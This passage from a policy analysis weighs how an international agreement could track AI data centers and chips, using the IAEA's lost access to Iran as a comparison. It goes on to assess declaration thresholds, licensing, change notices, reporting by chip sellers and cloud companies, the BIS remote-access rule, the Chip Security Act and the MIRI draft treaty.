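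The IAEA lost access to Iran's nuclear facilities after Israel attacked several of them in June 2025 and the United States attacked three. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures for resuming inspections, and in November Grossi reported that inspectors had been back to many of the undamaged sites. Iran ended the arrangement on November 20, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding more information. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, and the IAEA again stopped its work. Inspectors returned to Bushehr in June and September but had not entered any other facility by mid-November, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

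Iran told the IAEA in February that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In November its deputy foreign minister ruled out access to the damaged facilities until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Four Western governments rejected the safety argument for keeping inspectors out in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), noting that the IAEA saw no technical or nuclear safety reason to stay away.

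Damage from the June 2025 attacks can't fully explain Iran's refusal of inspections, because the IAEA confirmed that 13 of the declared facilities were unaffected, ten of them outside Bushehr. But Iran's security concern has some basis, since its enemies bombed facilities it had declared. Governments might hesitate to give an international body the exact locations of their largest AI data centers for the same reason.

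Before the first attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, and had verified all but 8 kg of it. The IAEA can no longer say how much of this uranium Iran has or where it is. Satellite images showed vehicles near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it, but not what they were carrying. Iran has also declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, without telling the IAEA precisely where it is. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026, and inspectors were still waiting for access two months later.

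Private ownership would have made little difference to this outcome. If a company refuses inspectors, its own government can obtain a warrant, fine the company or cut off its chip supply. If the government itself refuses, other states can only offer incentives or apply pressure. An AI agreement would therefore need to specify consequences for lost access, such as a halt to chip exports, that take effect without a new vote.

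Consequences for denying access would have to come quickly. If inspectors return to Iran, they can weigh and test the uranium that remains. AI inspectors who returned to a data center after a gap could count its chips, but they would have to rely on the operator's account of what the chips had done. During a year without access, a campus with 70,000 H100s could complete eight training runs of 10^26 operations each.

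## Ways to reduce the number of declarants

An agreement could reduce the work of declaring and inspecting data centers by requiring fewer parties to report. It could set a high declaration threshold, have each government license its sites and submit one declaration, collect reports from chip sellers or cloud companies, or concentrate chips at fewer sites. Governments could combine these approaches, since most rely on records that different companies already keep.

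### A high threshold

With a 100 MW threshold, only the operators of the largest campuses would report to their national authorities. By the earlier estimates, there might be 60 to 110 such sites worldwide, compared with 1,560 to 11,110 above 1 MW. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage thinks tracking the ten largest data centers may be very feasible, because each involves billions of dollars of investment. He expects the top 100 to be much harder to track, and the top 1,000 harder still.

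A high threshold does little about divided ownership or turnover. The Abilene campus is far above 100 MW and still involves at least six companies. Campuses under construction also change faster than any other sites. A company could avoid reporting by building two 60 MW sites instead of one 120 MW site, so the agreement would have to count linked sites together.

More efficient algorithms would gradually weaken any fixed threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given capability falls to a third each year. To keep covering the same capability, a 100 MW threshold would have to fall to about 33 MW after one year and 11 MW after two. The earlier estimates give 310 to 1,110 sites at 10 MW, so the list would become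 five to ten times as long in about two years.

### Licensed sites and one state declaration

If AI declarations followed the nuclear system, operators would report only to their national authority. The international body would deal with at most about 190 governments, and a few of them would declare most of the world's chips. Licensing each site would also settle in advance which company reports for a site with several owners.

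Under this design, national authorities do most of the work, and the international body would still need other evidence to find a site that a government left out.

Waiting for a license could cost companies far more than the paperwork. A building with 50,000 chips at $30,000 each contains $1.5 billion of equipment. If the chips lose their value evenly over five years, each month of delay costs the owner $25 million. The authority should therefore review the application during construction, so that a delay is less likely to leave finished equipment idle.

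Some governments are moving toward rules of this kind. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their graphics processor imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). In the United States, Representative Bill Foster plans to propose licenses for operating advanced chips, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Each chip would have to verify its license before connecting. A license attached to the chip would still apply after the chip is sold or moved, but other countries might refuse to depend on chips that need American permission to work.

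### Notices when something changes

Annual reports are slow, but authorities don't need to ask every site for frequent updates. They could require a notice only when something important happens. A workable set of rules might be:

| Event | Who notifies the national authority | When |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of a building | The new owner | Within 30 days |
| New operator or main user | The operator | Before the change |
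| Expansion | The operator | When it decides to build, and before the new chips start work |
| Large transfer of chips | The sender and the receiver | Before departure and on arrival |

If every notice arrives *d* days after a change, the share of entries out of date at any time is about 1 − e^(−λ*d*/365), where λ is the number of changes per entry per year. For the finished, rented building with 0.41 changes a year, the share is 3% under a 30-day limit, compared with 11% under quarterly reporting and 30% under annual reporting. For a campus under construction with four changes a year, it is 28% under a 30-day limit, compared with 95% under annual reporting. Advance notice of expansions would reduce the share further.

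Annual reports combined with notices would also require fewer filings than quarterly reports. If 1,360 sites each had 0.41 changes a year, their operators would file 1,360 annual reports and about 560 notices, instead of 5,440 quarterly reports. The annual report is still necessary because operators will forget some notices. If they forgot one in five, about 9% of entries would be out of date, slightly better than with quarterly reporting. A company could hide a transfer by not sending a notice, but only if the other party also sent none.

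### Reports from chip makers and sellers

National authorities could also start with the few companies that make AI chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, according to Scher and colleagues, and TSMC of Taiwan has about 90% of the market for making the most advanced processors. Each maker would report the serial number and buyer of every chip to its national authority, and anyone who resold a chip would report the new buyer. The authority could then contact buyers who had not declared a data center.

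Resale would add declarants and errors. If sellers reported 98% of sales and each chip changed hands three times, about 6% of the chips, or 23,500 out of 400,000, could no longer be traced through the register. Requiring buyers to report each sale too would cut that to about 480, assuming buyers and sellers made mistakes independently. That reduction would be well worth the extra paperwork.

A sales register shows who bought a chip but not necessarily where it is. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would address this for exports. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would give the Commerce Department a year to require covered chips to have a way of verifying their location before they can be exported. Acceptable methods would include regular on-site audits, certification by an American company that controls the chips, and signals between the chip and a trusted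 server. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

The bill has broad support but was not yet law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March, according to FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Chip Security Act* (2025). In November, the Senate's version of the annual defense bill included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Congress was still considering the measures on December 3, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

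The semiconductor industry's trade association called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account, according to Infobae. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. In reply, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points out that the bill does not require a kill switch or any other mechanism that could hinder the chip. This answers the fear of remote shutdown, but software that reports a location could still contain flaws.

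Nvidia has already begun to do some of this itself. In late November it said some foreign cloud companies would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies which chips they have and where they are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, while the Abilene campus alone is due to have 400,000.

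Neither the bill nor Nvidia's program would produce an international register. The bill covers chips that leave the United States, but more than half of the world's hyperscale capacity is inside the country. China is also unlikely to accept location data that only an American company can check. Older chips are another gap. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, but Nvidia says the diversion that authorities and the media have uncovered is insignificant.

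### Reports from cloud companies on large customers

Cloud companies can identify users who own no chips. If each reported the customers that rented more than a set amount of computing power, an authority could learn from a few companies about many AI developers, including those that rent chips in another country.

The United States now requires some of these checks. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by renting chips abroad. The rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or certain other countries, or to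 their subsidiaries.

Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores 15,824, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or a site of about 1.1 MW. The rule counts linked data centers together, and it applies even if the customer rents through an intermediary. It exempts systems that online shops and social networks use to recommend products or posts. Tencent's deal to use 100,000 of Oracle's chips in Southeast Asia would apparently need a license unless that exemption applied.

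Suppliers must ask whether a data center's customers come from the restricted countries, and BIS expects them to keep records of the data center's own checks. If the data center will not provide the information, the supplier must resolve the problem before proceeding, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also covers turnover, so a data center that starts serving a restricted customer above the threshold years after buying its chips needs permission at that point. Data centers that already had such customers have 90 days to get a license, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

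BIS's power to do this is less clear. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit authority. The Standard described the bill as still pending in early December. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, and may revise it.

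Even the new rule is unclear about who must declare some shipments. It requires licenses for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, but exempts American companies there if the shipments are reported. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the companies receiving the chips must file monthly reports, but according to Morrison Foerster, whoever exports or transfers the chips must do the reporting.

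The rule does not create a general list of cloud customers. A Japanese or American developer could rent 100,000 chips without appearing in any of these checks. An international agreement would need reports on every large customer, wherever it was based, and a way to add up each customer's use across cloud companies. Someone who rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers would have 7,000 in total but stay below the American threshold at each one. Companies that use only their own chips would not appear in cloud reports, so their data centers would have to report directly.

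### Moving chips into monitored sites

Governments could also shorten the list of declarants by moving chips into monitored facilities. A November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would require governments to place every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility declared to an international technical body. It would also ban training runs above 10^24 operations and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at every mental task. The institute, an American nonprofit, argues that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

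Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The threshold is 16 partly because very few individuals own that many and partly because, at realistic speeds, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the 10^24 limit. But a single server with eight newer chips exceeds the threshold if each chip does the work of 2.5 H100s.

Companies would still own their chips. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could generally stay where they are, with added security and monitoring. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 would move to larger sites, and their owners would use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

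National authorities would do most of the searching for clusters. Owners would have to report their clusters, and the authorities could check those reports against sales records, interview technicians, and use police powers if they suspected concealment. International inspectors would oversee the process. Within 120 days, each government would submit a register of its chips, listing their location, type, number and serial numbers, and it would update the register at least every 90 days. It would also give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer and wait for the technical body's approval.

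The authors do not expect authorities to find everything that quickly. Their more detailed plan starts with the largest clusters:

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | When authorities should have found them | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Authors' view of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | Uncertain |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | Quite difficult below this size |
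| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | Challenging |

The authors favor moving the chips because inspectors can't check how a chip is being used unless they know where it is, and present chips lack security features strong enough for remote checks. They expect such features to take two to five years to develop. They also argue that fewer sites would be easier to watch, and easier to disable if a country broke the agreement. Making sites easier to disable could make some governments less willing to join.

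The 16-chip threshold, about 22 kW at 1.4 kW per chip, would make the initial search very large. Extending the earlier threshold estimates to that size gives about 22,000 clusters in the concentrated pattern and 500,000 in the dispersed one. If everything below 1 MW then moved, inspectors would have about 1,560 to 11,110 sites to monitor. Concentration therefore makes continuing inspections much easier, but only after governments have found all the small owners.

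Moving the equipment is fairly cheap. A hall with 700 H100s contains about $21 million of chips. If the chips rent for $2 an hour and the move takes two weeks, the owner loses about $470,000 in rental income, or 2% of the chips' value. Leaving a lease early could cost more. A tenant with two years left on a 1 MW hall would owe $3.6 million, assuming rent of $150 per kW per month. The compensation and subsidized electricity proposed in the draft would shift some of this cost to governments.

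Finding space for the chips would be harder than finding trucks to move them. In a country with a million H100s, clusters below 1 MW might hold 3% to 20% of them, or 30,000 to 200,000 chips, according to the same estimates. The receiving sites would need room for these chips and 42 to 280 MW of power. Even xAI took four months to install 100,000 chips in Memphis. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments might have to build more data centers first. A distant site may also be unworkable for some users, such as a factory that needs an immediate response or a hospital that has to keep patient records in its own building.

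The transfer rules would add work after the move. A site with 10,000 chips that replaced about 800 a year could not wait two weeks for approval each time one failed. It would need to keep approved spares on site or receive them in batches of about 30 every two weeks. These burdens might be acceptable in an agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, but they would be excessive in one that only limited the largest training runs. That agreement could use a much higher threshold and leave nearly all chips in place.

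### Will the important computing stay concentrated?

All five designs work best if a few companies and sites control most of the relevant computing power. Disagreement over whether nuclear safeguards are a useful model for AI is mainly about whether this condition holds.

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that AI is too widely useful and too easy to spread for nuclear-style controls. Nuclear weapons need plutonium or enriched uranium, which few countries can obtain, but AI has no equivalent material. Chips are the closest match, and smugglers already move them past export controls. The commentary predicts that Chinese companies will eventually catch up with the few firms that now dominate chipmaking, and adds that people can copy a trained model indefinitely. It favors strengthening existing standard-setting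 bodies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, over creating an IAEA for AI.

Brundage considers the comparison between nuclear material and computing "better than many people think". He argues that computing supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones, because there is only one TSMC and one ASML, the Dutch company whose machines TSMC depends on. But he doesn't think an inspectorate would be enough, because countries went to war even though the IAEA's findings about Iran were widely accepted.

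The two sides agree that chipmaking is concentrated now, but disagree about how long that will last and whether it is enough. Improvements in algorithmic efficiency are strong evidence for the critics. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling to a third each year, work that takes a campus of 70,000 H100s today would take fewer than 300 in five years, which would fit in a 400 kW hall. An agreement to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability would therefore require monitoring more and more small sites. Scher and colleagues accept this, which is why their draft also restricts research on algorithms.

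The same trend is less of a problem for an agreement that covers only the most powerful models of the day. Developers can use efficiency gains to build better models on large campuses instead of equally good ones on small clusters, and the companies with the most chips would still have an advantage. Brundage's view is more convincing for this kind of agreement. The critics reply that freely available models a little behind the best may be good enough for most commercial, military and criminal uses.

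Training across several sites also weakens a system based on large buildings. This matters less if one company owns all the sites, since it could report them together. A developer that links many small clusters with different owners is a harder case. By the draft's figures, a hundred clusters of 16 H100s could together reach 10^24 operations in about a week if the connections caused no delay. The draft treats chips that work together as one cluster, but inspectors would have to discover that the clusters were linked.

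The data center market is becoming more concentrated. Data centers on companies' own premises held 56% of capacity in 2018 and 32% at the end of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. It expects their share to fall to 19% by 2031, while hyperscale operators' share rises from 48% to 67%. These figures include ordinary computing, but they suggest that reports from about 20 companies could cover a growing majority of the world's capacity.

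Computing capacity outside those companies can grow even as its share of the total falls. Synergy expects hyperscale capacity to more than triple by 2031. If it exactly tripled and made up 67% of the total, capacity elsewhere would be about 36% larger than in 2025. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. Reports from the largest companies could therefore cover a larger share of all chips while leaving more chips undeclared.
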